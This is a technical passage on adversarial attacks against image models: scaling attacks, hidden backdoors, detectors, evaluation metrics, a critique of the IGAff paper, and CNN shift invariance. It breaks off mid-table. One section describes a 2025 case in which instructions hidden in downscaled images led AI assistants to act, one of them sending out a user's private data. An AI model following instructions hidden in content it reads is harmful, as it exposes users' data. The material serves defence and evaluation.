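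They then attacked four commercial image-recognition services whose input size and resizing method they did not know. A hundred likely sizes, two libraries and three methods made only 600 combinations, and 150 test images were enough to cover them all. The researchers then altered 935 photographs of other subjects so that each would shrink to the same picture of a sheep. Three services gave "sheep" or "goat" as the most likely label for every photograph. The fourth tagged more than 60 percent of them "sheep" with a confidence above 0.9. The results show that keeping the settings secret gives little protection, but they may not apply to these services today, because all four companies acknowledged the problem in 2019 and three were already fixing it.

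Other processing before the resize can disrupt the attack. Cropping may remove the pixels that the attacker changed or shift the sampling points, and a blur or a rotation mixes the values of neighboring pixels. But Xiao and colleagues point out that an attacker who knows about such a step can often adjust for it. Some pairs of pictures are also hard to combine. A white source can hide a black target only with dark dots, which people may notice.

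### Whether people notice

Quiring and colleagues tested the attack's effect on the model and the image's appearance at full size. They made 600 pairs of ImageNet photographs with ratios from 2 to 10 and used VGG19, a convolutional network with an input of 224 by 224 pixels. They counted the effect on the model as a success if the network's five most likely labels for the shrunken image and for the target shared at least one label. The attack met this test for nearly every pair with all the unsmoothed methods, and even for 87 percent of pairs with Pillow's smoothed bilinear resizing.

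To test whether people would notice the hidden picture, a user study showed attacked pictures to 36 people. They chose one or more of three classes they could see: the source, the hidden picture and an unrelated class. The attack succeeded only if they chose the source alone. With OpenCV and TensorFlow, people missed most of the hidden pictures at scaling ratios above 5. With Pillow's bilinear and bicubic resizing, people always noticed the hidden picture. Smoothing therefore makes the attack obvious to people, but it doesn't stop an attacker from controlling the model's input.

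The study also casts some doubt on the earlier attack on online services. The photographs in that attack were 800 by 600 pixels, so the vertical ratio was below 3, and people might have noticed the sheep in many of them.

Quiring and colleagues next designed attacks against the safer methods. For Pillow, they allowed large changes to only two pixels per kernel and small changes to the rest. This worked on none of 120 pairs with bilinear resizing and on one with bicubic resizing, where the hidden picture was plainly visible. Against area scaling, they tried spreading the change evenly over each block and, separately, changing as few pixels as possible. Both gave the model the target image every time, but the target was always visible at full size. The typical difference from the source was roughly 95 grey levels out of 255 with the first method and 118 with the second. Even with sources that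 already resembled the target, the differences were about 40 and 64 levels.

### What smoothing costs

*Downscaling Attack and Defense* (Lohn, 2020) measured how smoothing affects accuracy. Lohn resized 1,000 ImageNet photographs to 2,000 by 2,000 pixels, hid another photograph of 299 by 299 pixels in each, and shrank the results with TensorFlow's bilinear method. Inception-v3 takes inputs of 299 by 299 pixels, the size the attack was made for, while VGG16 takes 224 by 224. The table gives the percentage of images for which each network chose the label of the large picture or of the hidden one. The unaltered pictures had nothing hidden in them, so their matches with the "hidden" label are due to chance.

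| Pictures and resizing | Inception-v3, large | Inception-v3, hidden | VGG16, large | VGG16, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered, no smoothing | 86.9 | 0.2 | 71.3 | 0.1 |
| Attacked, no smoothing | 0.2 | 86.6 | 34.3 | 0.0 |
| Unaltered, smoothing | 85.0 | 0.2 | 69.0 | 0.1 |
| Attacked, smoothing | 82.1 | 0.3 | 67.7 | 0.1 |

Without smoothing, Inception-v3 classified the hidden pictures as accurately as it classifies ordinary ones. Smoothing removed the hidden pictures and reduced accuracy on unaltered photographs by about two percentage points, probably because it blurs them slightly. The attack did not match VGG16's input size, so VGG16 never identified the hidden pictures more often than chance. But enough stray pixels survived resizing to halve its accuracy, so an attacker who guesses the wrong size can still do harm.

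Lohn's attacker did not adapt to the smoothing, so the last row shows how well smoothing works against an attack that wasn't designed to beat it. Quiring and colleagues tested area scaling against attacks that were adapted to it. Lohn also reports that smoothing can be orders of magnitude slower on large images, which may matter for live video.

### Repairing the picture first

A defender who can't change the resizing method can repair the picture before it is resized. Quiring and colleagues' filter finds the pixels that the resize will read and replaces each with the median of the surrounding pixels, leaving out any others that the resize will read. At a ratio of 4, the surrounding window is 8 by 8 pixels. The filter discards the pixels the attacker changed, and the median changes little unless about half the values in the window change.

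The filter stopped every attack in their test that had fooled both the network and people. It restored the original prediction for at least 99.6 percent of attacked pictures and kept it for about 99 percent of unaltered ones. Restoring the prediction is its main advantage over area scaling, which can leave enough of the hidden picture to cause a different error. A faster version, which takes one random pixel from the window instead of the median, restored 88 to 98 percent of predictions. When the researchers attacked the median filter itself, the attack began to work only after they changed about 40 percent of the pixels in each window, and even changing 20 percent left clear traces.

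These defences protect only the resizing step, not the model. Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz (2022), in *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks*, built a black-box attack that jointly exploits weaknesses in the resizing step, its defence and the classifier, and found most existing scaling defences ineffective against it. An attacker who needs only a wrong label may succeed with a much smaller change than replacing the whole picture. A pipeline with safe resizing therefore still needs the tests for pixel noise and transformations.

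### Hiding changes to training data

An attacker who can add pictures to a training set can use a scaling attack to hide what the model will learn from them. In *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks*, Quiring and Rieck (2020) tested this on CIFAR-10 pictures enlarged from 32 to 256 pixels, with TensorFlow's bilinear resizing.

In the first experiment, the attackers planted a backdoor, a pattern that makes the trained model give a chosen answer whenever it appears. They put a black square in the corner of some training pictures and gave those pictures the chosen label. With 5 percent of the training set altered, the model gave that label to nearly every test picture with the square. The success rate was no lower when the square was hidden in the full-size pictures and appeared only after resizing, though a close look at the full-size pictures could still reveal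 unusual noise in the corner.

They also tried an attack that leaves all the labels correct. They blended a copy of one test picture, at 30 percent strength, into training pictures of another class, so that the model learned to put the test picture in that class. A scaling attack hid the copy even from close inspection and only slightly reduced the success rate. People who check training pictures should therefore look at them at the size the model receives.

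These were laboratory attacks. Xiao and colleagues had already warned in 2019 that scaling attacks could hide altered training data, but they had no evidence that anyone had used them this way.

### Detecting an attacked picture

Safe resizing blocks an attack without revealing that someone tried one. A defender who wants to find altered pictures in a training set, or trace the person who uploads them, needs a detector.

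Xiao and colleagues suggested detecting these attacks by shrinking the picture, enlarging it again and comparing the number of pixels at each brightness level before and after. This process blurs an ordinary photograph but turns an attacked one into a different picture. Quiring and Rieck showed that the check is easy to evade, because an attacker can adjust the hidden picture so that its brightness levels match those of the source.

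Quiring, Müller and Rieck (2023), in *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning*, compared the known detectors with new ones. Several of the new ones use the regular spacing of the changed pixels. A Fourier transform, which breaks a picture down into waves of different frequencies, turns that spacing into bright peaks at predictable places. If the resize produces an image of m′ by n′ pixels and the centre of the spectrum is at (c_m, c_n), the peaks lie at

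$$(c_m+k_1m',\; c_n+k_2n')$$

for small whole numbers k₁ and k₂. With a target of 224 by 224 pixels, they are 224 positions apart. Ordinary pictures can have peaks too, for example from the bars of a car's radiator grille, so a detector should look only where an attack would put them.

The test used 585 attacked and 585 unaltered photographs for each resizing method. Half of the photographs were used to set each detector's threshold, with a target of wrongly flagging 1 percent of unaltered ones, and the other half were used to measure accuracy. The table gives accuracy in percent, where guessing would score 50.

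| Detector | Whole picture replaced | Small black square hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Distance of peaks from the expected places | 100.0 | 81.0 |
| Strength of the spectrum at the expected places | 99.9 | 89.8 |
| Repair with the median filter, compare by SSIM | 99.8 | 50.2 |
| Shrink, enlarge and compare pixel by pixel | 98.5 | 49.7 |
| Repair, compare small patches at full size | 96.5 | 76.4 |
| Count peaks anywhere in the spectrum | 50.0 | 50.0 |

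The last detector comes from *Decamouflage* (Kim, Zheng and colleagues, 2020), which reported 99.9 percent accuracy for a combination of three checks. In the later test, the check that counts peaks did no better than guessing, but the one that shrinks and enlarges an image, then compares it with the original pixel by pixel, reached 98.5 percent. High accuracy for a combined detector therefore doesn't show that each check works on its own.

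For the small square, the detectors' overall accuracy is higher than the share of attacks they caught, because half the test pictures were unaltered and the detectors passed about 99 percent of those. The best detector's accuracy of 89.8 percent means it caught about 81 percent of the attacks. The patch method, with 76.4 percent accuracy, caught only about 54 percent, although the paper describes this group of methods as catching at least three attacks in four.

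Attackers can also hide the peaks. When Quiring and colleagues weakened the telltale frequencies, the spectrum-strength detector's accuracy on whole-picture attacks fell from 99.9 to 63 percent. However, the attack's success rate also fell, to 84 percent, and the pictures lost brightness and contrast. Adding false peaks worked better, reducing the peak-distance detector's accuracy to 50 percent while 98 percent of the attacks still succeeded. Detection by shrinking and enlarging the picture is harder to evade, because the enlarged copy has to show the hidden picture. The researchers therefore recommend combining both kinds of detector with safe resizing.

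Even a good detector produces many false alarms when attacks are rare. If one upload in 10,000 is an attack and the detector wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest, it raises about 100 false alarms for each real attack. That may be acceptable for a one-time check of a training set, but a live service shouldn't reject pictures just because the detector flags them.

### Assistants that read images

The attack can do more harm when the system is an AI assistant that reads text in pictures and can act on it. In August 2025, the security company Trail of Bits reported making images with hidden instructions that became readable only after the system shrank the images. Several widely used assistants followed the instructions. In one demonstration, an assistant with access to other software sent out a user's private data, although the user had seen only the harmless-looking full-size image.

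Trail of Bits recommended limiting the size of uploads instead of shrinking them, and showing users the exact image the model receives if the system has to resize it. It also recommended that an assistant ask for confirmation before any sensitive action, particularly one prompted by text in an image.

The confirmation step matters because safe resizing may protect assistants less than it protects classifiers. Quiring and colleagues' attacks had to hide a whole photograph, but an attack on an assistant only has to hide a few legible words. Area scaling removes text that exists only in the sampled pixels, but it keeps faint text that a person overlooks at full size, and a preview helps only if the user looks at it carefully.

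### Checking a pipeline

The defender first has to list every resize between the original file and the model. A web page may shrink an upload before sending it, a server may make a smaller copy for storage, and the model's own software may resize that copy again. One weak step is enough to cause a problem. Suppose area scaling shrinks a picture from 896 to 448 pixels on each side, and nearest-neighbour resizing then shrinks it to 224. The second step uses one pixel in four, and each of those is an average of four original pixels, so only a quarter of the original pixels determine the result.

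The steps open to attack may include the camera's own processing. *Adversarial RAW* (Li and Chen, 2022) altered raw sensor data so that the camera's normal processing turned it into a scaling attack. The attack requires access to the raw data, so it mainly concerns systems that accept raw files or receive them over an unprotected connection.

For each resize, the defender should record the library, its version, the method and whether smoothing is on. Lohn found in 2020 that TensorFlow and OpenCV were vulnerable by default, while scikit-image smoothed by default. Defaults can change between versions, and a developer may switch to a faster library without noticing that its "bilinear" method works differently.

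A simple test avoids relying on the documentation. Make a grey picture of 2,240 by 2,240 pixels in which each pixel is randomly 64 or 192, save it without lossy compression, and shrink it to 224 by 224. The original pixel values have a standard deviation of 64. Averaging many pixels cancels most of the variation, while copying a few preserves it:

| Resizing method | Standard deviation after shrinking |
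|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour | 64 |
| Bicubic, without smoothing | 41 |
| Bilinear, without smoothing | 32 |
| Area | 6 |
| Bilinear, with smoothing | 4 |

A result above about 30 means that a few original pixels determine each pixel in the resized image. The test works because the standard deviation and the size of the smallest harmful change both depend on the same sum of squared weights.

If a step fails the test, the defender can switch it to area scaling or turn smoothing on. The model may have learned from pictures resized with the old method, and Kim and colleagues warn of compatibility problems. The defender should therefore measure clean accuracy again. If accuracy falls too far, the defender can keep the old method and use the median filter. Xiao and colleagues also suggest removing random rows or columns before the resize, which makes the sampled pixels unpredictable, but they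 report no test of this.

The defender can then run the detectors on stored pictures and a sample of new uploads. The defender can also keep the resized image with each prediction, so that anyone who investigates an error, labels training data or approves an assistant's action can see the image the model received.

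## Measuring an attack and checking a published one

People usually sum up an attack with one success rate, which depends on which pictures they counted, how many queries they allowed and how much the altered pictures differed from the originals. The Affine Genetic Attack, published in September 2025, is useful to check because its paper includes enough detail for a reader to work out where the headline figures come from.

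### Which pictures count

An attack can succeed only on a picture that the model classified correctly before the attack. Suppose a model gets 800 of 1,000 unaltered pictures right. An attack turns 100 of those into errors and, by luck, turns 40 of the 200 wrong answers into right ones. The attack success rate is 100/800, or 12.5 percent. Robust accuracy is 700/1,000, or 70 percent, because a picture that the model gets wrong even without an attack can't count as robust. A tester who ran the model on all the altered pictures would find 740 right answers and report 74 percent.

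A tester who runs several attacks should combine the results picture by picture. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a checklist for such tests, recommend taking the worst attack for each picture:

$$\text{robust accuracy}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\min_a\,c(i,a).$$

Here N is the number of pictures, and c(i, a) is 1 if the model classifies picture i correctly under attack a and 0 otherwise. "No attack" is one of the options for a. Suppose a model classifies every unaltered picture correctly, and two attacks each make it misclassify 30 percent of them. Its accuracy under each attack alone is 70 percent, but if the two misclassified sets have no pictures in common, its robust accuracy is 40 percent.

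The same rule applies to repeated runs of a random search. In *Square Attack*, Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019) ran their search 50 times on some digit classifiers and counted the attack on a picture as successful if any run fooled the classifier. An attacker can keep the best run, so averaging accuracy over the runs can understate the attack.

### Queries and equal budgets

The average number of queries can be misleading even when rival attacks are given the same pictures, allowed range and query budget, as they should be. Andriushchenko and colleagues compared Square Attack with SimBA, an earlier search that adds small fixed patterns one at a time. Both attacked Inception-v3 with noise under an L2 limit, using up to 10,000 queries per picture.

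| Attack | Pictures it failed on | Average queries, own successes | Average queries, pictures that every attack solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimBA | 35.5% | 651 | 647 |
| Square Attack | 7.1% | 1,100 | 352 |

Square Attack seems slower in the third column only because it also succeeds on hard pictures, which take many queries. On the pictures where all three attacks in the comparison succeeded, it uses about half as many queries as SimBA.

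Roith and colleagues avoid the problem by also giving the average over all runs. If an attack fails on a share F of pictures after using its whole budget Q, and needs q queries on average when it succeeds, that average is

$$(1-F)\,q+F\,Q.$$

In one ImageNet test, consensus-based optimisation failed on 1.5 percent of pictures and took 417 queries on average when it succeeded. Counting each failure as the full budget of 10,000 queries raises the average by a third, to about 560. The median for successful attacks was only 120, so a report should give the median too.

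### Intervals

With n pictures, a measured share p has a 95 percent interval of roughly

$$p\pm1.96\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}.$$

A robust accuracy of 50 percent measured on 1,000 pictures has a 95 percent confidence interval of about 3 points either way. When two attacks are tested on the same pictures, the tester can compare them more precisely by counting only the pictures on which they disagree. If only the first attack succeeds on 30 of the 1,000 pictures and only the second succeeds on another 15, the difference is 1.5 points, with an interval of about 1.3 points either way.

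This interval covers only the variation from the choice of pictures. Rerunning the search with new random numbers or retraining the model also adds variation, so a figure after a "±" sign is of little use unless readers are told what varied.

### Keeping the finished picture in range

The limits must hold for the picture the attack returns, measured against the original. Roith and colleagues describe three ways to enforce a limit on pixel noise. The program can clip a candidate just before each query but let the search wander outside the limit, it can move the candidate itself back after each step, or it can rewrite the problem so that no candidate can leave the range. For an angle limited to 30 degrees either way, the rewritten version would be

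$$\theta=30\tanh(s),$$

where the search may give s any value.

The choice also affects how well the search works. When Roith and colleagues only clipped before each query, one evolutionary method failed on 0.5 percent of CIFAR-10 pictures and averaged 984 queries when it succeeded. With the rewritten problem, the method never failed and averaged 840 queries. They explain that clipping creates flat areas, where different candidates produce the same picture and so get the same score.

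### Checking that the search works

Carlini and colleagues suggest catching a weak search by running the doubling test described earlier, comparing the search with plain random search, and trying it on a model known to be weak. Allowing a wider range of changes should also never make an attack less successful.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* also treats a gradient-free attack that beats a gradient attack as a sign that the model is hiding its gradients. That rule suits pixel noise, but for rotations and shifts, grid search beats gradient attacks even on ordinary models, so the result may only mean that the loss surface is rough. Carlini and colleagues warn against following their checklist mechanically, and say that passing every item is neither necessary nor sufficient.

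*Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) applies the list to Sabre, a published defence. In Sabre's original test, the model was more accurate under an attack with 100 gradient steps than under an attack with one. More steps can't make a properly working attack weaker, so these figures are enough to show that the test was faulty. The test also reported 30 percent accuracy for a rival defence whose true accuracy was above 90 percent.

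A tester can also plant a weakness and see whether the search finds it. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) does this for pixel noise by building a new two-class problem from the original classifier so that adversarial examples always exist. An attack that finds none is too weak. For rotations and shifts, a tester could more simply wrap the model in a program that returns a wrong answer within a small region of the allowed angles and shifts. If that region covers 1 percent of the allowed settings, 300 random tries should find it for about 95 percent of pictures.

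### The two affine attacks

Echim, Preda and colleagues (2025), in *IGAff*, introduced the Affine Transformation Attack (ATA) and the Affine Genetic Attack (AGA). Both need the model's confidences but not its gradients, and both work on a batch of pictures at a time, 32 in these experiments. They score a batch by

$$f=\frac{1}{1+e^{-L}},$$

where L is the model's loss on the batch. The score rises with the loss, so both put candidates in the same order.

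ATA is a random search:

1. Score the unaltered batch.
2. Give each original picture its own random rotation of up to 3 degrees either way, shift of up to 5 percent, scaling of up to 5 percent and shear of up to 1 degree.
3. Score the whole altered batch, and keep it if it beats the best so far.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there have been seven tries.

AGA works on three copies of the batch:

1. Mutate each copy with probability 0.3. A mutation applies one random affine change from the same ranges to the whole batch, then adds a random amount between 0 and 0.1 to every colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1.
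2. With probability 0.3, swap the top rows of the first two copies, down to a random row.
3. Score the three copies and replace all of them with the best one.
4. Repeat for seven rounds.

The paper gives the limit on the shift as 0.05 and calls it an angle, but it is presumably a fraction of the picture's width. For a picture 224 pixels wide, that would be about 11 pixels.

Echim and colleagues tested both attacks on two convolutional networks, ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121, and two transformers, Swin V2 and the Vision Transformer (ViT). The table gives accuracy in percent on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. For the last column, they also trained each network on pictures made by AGA.

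| Network | Unaltered pictures | Under ATA | Under AGA | Under AGA, after training on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 71.0 | 52.7 | 27.8 | 46.8 |
| DenseNet-121 | 75.2 | 57.0 | 29.4 | 49.0 |
| Swin V2 | 83.6 | 74.5 | 33.7 | 65.4 |
| ViT | 85.4 | 81.2 | 30.8 | 71.9 |

The ViT loses 4 points under ATA and 55 under AGA. The gap is too large to be due to chance, because the test set has about 11,000 pictures and the result under AGA varied by only about one point over five runs. But the two attacks differ in several ways, so the genetic algorithm may not be what causes the gap.

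### Why AGA does more damage

ATA starts from the original pictures on every try, so its results stay within the stated limits, whereas AGA starts each round from the previous winner, so its changes add up. The table covers each kind of change separately.

| Change | Limit for one step, and for ATA as a whole | Largest total after seven AGA mutations |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 3° | 21° |
| Shift | 5% of width | 35% of width |
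| Scale | 0.95 to 1.05 | 0.70 to 1.41 |
| Shear | 1° | about 7° |
| Noise added to a colour value | 0.1 (ATA adds none) | 0.7 |

These extremes are very unlikely. At least one copy mutates in 66 percent of rounds, or 4.6 rounds out of seven on average. Random turns partly cancel, so the total after that many mutations would typically be around 4 degrees.

AGA only adds to colour values, so its noise doesn't cancel. Each mutation raises the average colour value by 0.05 before clipping. If AGA keeps the mutated copy whenever there is one, which is likely because damage usually raises the loss, a typical picture ends up 0.23 brighter, or 59 levels out of 255. AGA is therefore partly a brightness attack. Each affine step also interpolates the picture again, which softens it.

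The published pictures are consistent with this account. Echim and colleagues note that an attacked cactus is much brighter than the original, that the outline of Mars is deformed, and that AGA smooths some edges. People could probably still recognise most pictures after such changes, although the paper reports no check by human labellers. Many of the errors may therefore reflect real weaknesses, but they aren't evidence about rotations of up to 3 degrees.

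*Nearly Solved?* (2024), which attacks detectors of faked video, shows that a genetic attack can avoid the drift. The attack keeps every candidate within a fixed noise limit around the original picture, carries the best ones unchanged into the next generation, and stops at the first success. The paper counts successes only on fakes that the detector had caught before the attack.

AGA runs the model 21 times per picture, and ATA runs it eight times, counting its run on the unaltered batch. The extra runs probably explain little of the gap, because about 14 of AGA's 21 score a copy that hasn't changed since the previous round. The two attacks therefore try about the same number of new pictures.

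Crossover probably explains little too. It combines two versions of the same picture, and in about half the rounds they are identical. With these settings, an average run includes about one swap that changes anything. That swap joins the top of one version to the bottom of another, so the result may no longer be an affine transformation of the original. Echim and colleagues varied the crossover probability from 0 to 1 and found it made little difference. Because the population was only three near-copies, this doesn't show whether crossover helps in a larger and more varied one.

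Their other tests also suggest that noise accumulates over the rounds. Going from one round to ten raised AGA's success rate by as much as 40 to 45 points, but ATA's by only 0.5 to 4. More noise also made AGA stronger. They tried noise limits from 0 to 1, but the results at the upper end are uninformative because a black pixel there has a 50% chance of being fully white after two mutations.

### One score for a whole batch

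Both attacks choose between whole batches, which makes the search much weaker than choosing for each picture separately, though both methods take the same number of queries. Suppose a tenth of the permitted transformations fool the model on any given picture. Keeping the worst of seven tries for each picture would fool the model on 1 − 0.9⁷, or 52 percent, of pictures. Keeping the worst of seven batches of 32 would fool it on only about 18 percent, because lucky and unlucky draws nearly cancel within each batch.

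The ViT's 81 percent under ATA is therefore probably well above its true robust accuracy for these ranges. The doubling test would miss the problem because ATA barely improves with more rounds, so the search looks complete. A planted weakness would expose it, because ATA would find the box far less often than the formula for random tries predicts.

### The success rate and the ranking of models

Echim and colleagues define the attack success rate as

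$$\Big(1-\frac{\text{accuracy under attack}}{\text{accuracy without attack}}\Big)\times100.$$

This matches the usual definition only if the accuracy under attack leaves out pictures the model got wrong before the attack, but they describe that accuracy as covering the whole attacked test set. In the example of 1,000 pictures, the formula would give 7.5 percent instead of 12.5 percent. The result can be negative if the attack corrects more answers than it makes wrong.

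They conclude that transformers are significantly more vulnerable than convolutional networks to AGA unless the transformers have trained on it, but that depends on how vulnerability is measured. The table rounds their results to whole percentages, with the relative drop from the formula in brackets. Caltech-256 has photographs of 257 kinds of object, and Food-101 has photographs of 101 dishes.

| Dataset | ResNet-18 | DenseNet-121 | Swin V2 | ViT |
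|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech-256 | 47 (41) | 51 (39) | 51 (43) | 62 (30) |
| Food-101 | 33 (55) | 36 (54) | 36 (56) | 41 (50) |
| Tiny ImageNet | 28 (61) | 29 (61) | 34 (60) | 31 (64) |

The ViT has the smallest relative drop on two of the three datasets, and a transformer has the highest accuracy under attack on each dataset. Transformers lose more points in some rows because they start from a higher accuracy. Accuracy under attack is usually more useful for choosing a model than the size of the drop.

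The paper also gives two different sets of results for the untargeted AGA on Caltech-256. The relative drop for Swin V2 is 43 percent in one table, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points over five runs, and 63 percent in another. For the other three networks, the drops differ by 11 to 14 points between the tables. The paper doesn't explain these differences, which are much larger than the run-to-run variation it reports.

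### What training on the attack changes

After training on AGA's pictures, the ViT classified 72 percent of Tiny ImageNet correctly under AGA, up from 31 percent, while its accuracy on unaltered pictures fell only from 85.4 to 84.0 percent. The improvement may not extend to other attacks. Carlini and colleagues advise against testing a model only with the attack it trained on, because it may have adapted to that attack in particular. The ViT may have learned only to handle brighter, slightly softened pictures. A grid of rotations and shifts, or darkening instead of brightening, would test whether it learned anything more general.

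When used as extra training data, ATA's pictures raised accuracy on unaltered pictures in seven of the 12 combinations of network and dataset. The average change over all 12 was a gain of 0.3 points, and the largest gain was 2.2 points, for Swin V2 on Food-101. AGA's pictures raised accuracy in three combinations but lowered it by 0.5 points on average. Echim and colleagues don't compare this with training on random affine changes, which would take less computing because they require no search.

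The paper's abstract claims an accuracy improvement of up to 8.82 percent over similar methods. That figure compares a ViT's 85.42 percent on Tiny ImageNet with the 76.60 percent another paper reported for DenseNet-121. The ViT had not been trained on pictures from either attack, so the improvement comes from using a different network. With DenseNet-121, the best result from Echim and colleagues was 75.3 percent, below the other paper's 76.60 percent.

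### The comparison with Square Attack and Pixle

Echim and colleagues compare their attacks with two established ones that also need only confidences. One of these, Square Attack, starts by covering the picture with stripes one pixel wide, in which every colour value goes up or down by the full limit ε. At each step it picks a random square and sets the noise in it to +ε or −ε, with one sign for each colour channel. It keeps the change if this reduces the correct class's lead over the highest-scoring other class. The squares start at 5 percent of the picture's area, or 50 pixels wide on a 224-pixel picture, and get smaller as the search goes on. The program clips the noise after every step, so the finished picture is always within the limit.

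Andriushchenko and colleagues tested Square Attack on 1,000 ImageNet pictures with ε at 0.05. On the pictures that ResNet-50 and VGG-16 had classified correctly, its failure rate rounded to zero, and it needed an average of 73 queries for ResNet-50 and 31 for VGG-16. The median for VGG-16 was one query, so the starting stripes alone fooled that model on at least half of those pictures.

*Pixle* (Pomponi, Scardapane and Uncini, 2022) adds no new colours, because it copies a small patch of pixels, 3 by 3 in the main tests, to random places elsewhere in the picture. It tries up to 50 such changes, keeps the one that most lowers the confidence in the correct class, and starts again from there up to 100 times. On 1,000 correctly classified ImageNet pictures, it fooled ResNet-50 on 98 percent after 341 queries on average, changing about 156 pixels per picture. Copying one pixel at a time changed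 only 29 pixels per picture, but it took 1,417 queries and succeeded on 94.5 percent of the pictures.

The comparison in *IGAff* uses 12 Caltech-256 pictures and one network, Swin V2, which got all 12 right before the attacks.

| Attack | Pictures broken, out of 12 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| AGA | 8 | 39% to 86% |
| ATA | 6 | 25% to 75% |
| Square Attack | 5 | 19% to 68% |
| Pixle | 4 | 14% to 61% |

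The intervals overlap so much that the order could easily be chance. The pictures also probably aren't a random sample. On the full test set, ATA lowered this network's accuracy by only 12 percent in relative terms. If it broke 12 percent of pictures, it would have about a one in 700 chance of breaking at least six out of 12 random ones. Perhaps Echim and colleagues chose pictures on which their attacks had visible effects, which would favour those attacks.

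Echim and colleagues also give no query budget or noise limit for the two rivals. Pixle succeeded only four times out of 12, far below its published 98 percent, perhaps because it had far fewer queries, although Swin V2 may also be harder to fool. Echim and colleagues fairly call the comparison qualitative, since it shows what the four kinds of altered picture look like but can't rank the attacks.

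### The targeted attack

For a targeted attack, the paper replaces the loss in the score with L_c, the loss measured against the class c that the attacker wants. For a single picture, L_c is minus the logarithm of that class's probability p_c, so the printed score becomes

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-L_c}}=\frac{1}{1+p_c}.$$

If the model gives the target class a probability of 0.9, the score is 0.53. If it gives 0.01, the score is 0.99. Both algorithms keep the candidate with the highest score, so as printed they move away from the target class. Removing the minus sign in front of L_c would fix this. According to the accompanying text, the attack looks for the smallest loss against the target, so the formula may only be a misprint.

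The results suggest that the program may have used the formula as printed, though only the code could show whether it did. On the networks that hadn't trained on its pictures, the untargeted AGA caused relative drops of 44 to 63 percent in this experiment. The largest drop in any targeted test was 7.77 percent, and many were close to zero or slightly negative. A less certain model usually gives every wrong class a little more probability, so a search for a higher p_c would probably have accepted many damaging mutations and lowered accuracy much further. With the printed score, the search would reject those mutations and keep pictures close to the originals.

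The 7.77 percent comes from the same relative-drop formula, so it doesn't measure how many pictures the model assigned to the wanted class, as a targeted success rate usually would. The paper's remarks about which networks are most vulnerable to targeted attacks therefore need new measurements.

### The missing controls

A few more runs on the same networks and pictures would distinguish between the possible causes of the gap between 81 and 31 percent. Each run should use the worst candidate for each individual picture.

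| Run | Question it would answer |
|---|---|
| AGA with noise but no affine changes | How much damage do noise and brightening do by themselves? |
| AGA with noise between −0.05 and 0.05 | Does the brightening matter, or the graininess? |
| AGA with affine changes but no noise | Do small turns and shifts add up to many errors? |
| AGA with the total change held to ATA's limits and total noise to 0.1 | Does the attack still work within its stated range? |
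| Random search with 21 queries, from the range AGA really covers | Does selection over several rounds add anything? |

The third run may already have been partly done, since the paper tests a range of noise limits starting at 0, but it doesn't discuss the 0 setting separately. The paper lists studying each affine transformation separately as future work.

To make the random search a fair comparison, the tester can apply 4 or 5 random mutations in a row to the original picture, run the model once on the result, and repeat this 21 times with new random numbers. If accuracy again falls to about 31 percent, accumulated damage explains the result without evolution. If accuracy stays well above that, selection is making the attack more effective.

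## Why small shifts, crops and noise change the answer

A search finds changes that fool a model, but to fix the model, a developer also needs to know the cause. The network may discard information about position, or it may have been trained only on pictures framed one way. It may rely on fine detail that the change destroyed. The error may also come from a border that the tester's program added.

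### How a convolutional network loses a one-step shift

A convolutional layer applies the same small filter at every position, so when the picture moves, the layer's output moves with it. Many networks then average the last layer's output over all positions. Apart from effects at the border, this would make the answer independent of where the object is if every layer kept all its values. But to save computation, most networks keep only every second value at several points in the network, which is called subsampling.

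*Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (Zhang, 2019) shows the effect on a row of eight numbers. In this example, a max-pooling layer splits the row into pairs and keeps the larger number of each pair. In the shifted row, every number has moved one place to the left, except the first, which has moved to the end.

| | Original | Shifted by one step |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0 |
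| Larger number of each pair | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| Average of the output | 0.5 | 1 |

The average has doubled, even though the input has the same numbers in the same circular order. This happens because the layer keeps only every second maximum, not because it takes maximums. If it kept the maximum of every neighbouring pair, including overlapping ones, the original row would give 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, and shifting the input would only shift that sequence. Keeping every second value gives 0, 1, 0, 1 from the odd places or 1, 1, 1, 1 from the even ones.

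This is aliasing, which also produces false stripes in badly shrunken photographs. The sampling theorem requires at least two samples for each repeat of the finest pattern, so a layer that keeps every second value can't represent a pattern that repeats more often than every four places. The overlapping maxima contain a pattern that alternates at every place. Subsampling keeps only its high points or only its low points, so the pattern looks like a change in the overall level.

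Zhang's remedy smooths the values before discarding any. It replaces each of the overlapping maxima with a weighted average of itself (weight 1/2) and its two neighbours (weight 1/4 each), which removes the alternating pattern. The layer then outputs 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 for the original row and 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 for the shifted one. The outputs still differ, but both average 0.75, so a network that averaged at this point would give the same answer for both rows.

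Most networks have more layers after this one, which can bring the problem back. Suppose the next layer sets every value below 0.8 to zero. The original becomes 0, 1, 0, 1 and the shifted version becomes 0, 0, 0, 0. Azulay and Weiss (2018) give a similar example in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* and conclude that smoothing before subsampling guarantees invariance only in a network without such thresholds. Whether a real network is invariant depends on the weights it has learned.

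### One-pixel shifts in trained networks

Subsampling factors multiply across layers. Five layers that each keep every second value in each direction together keep one in 32, so only shifts by multiples of 32 pixels are certain to move the network's internal values without changing them. Azulay and Weiss give a factor of 60 for Inception-ResNet-v2, so exact invariance holds for only one in 3,600 two-dimensional shifts.

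To measure how often this changes the answer, they tested six trained ImageNet networks on 1,000 pictures each. In one test, they took a random crop, resized it to the network's input size, and compared it with a crop taken one pixel away diagonally. In another, they shrank the whole picture until its shorter side was 100 pixels, placed it on a black background and moved it by one pixel. The table gives the percentage of pictures whose label changed, for networks from two software libraries.

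| Network | Library | Ordinary crop | Small picture on black |
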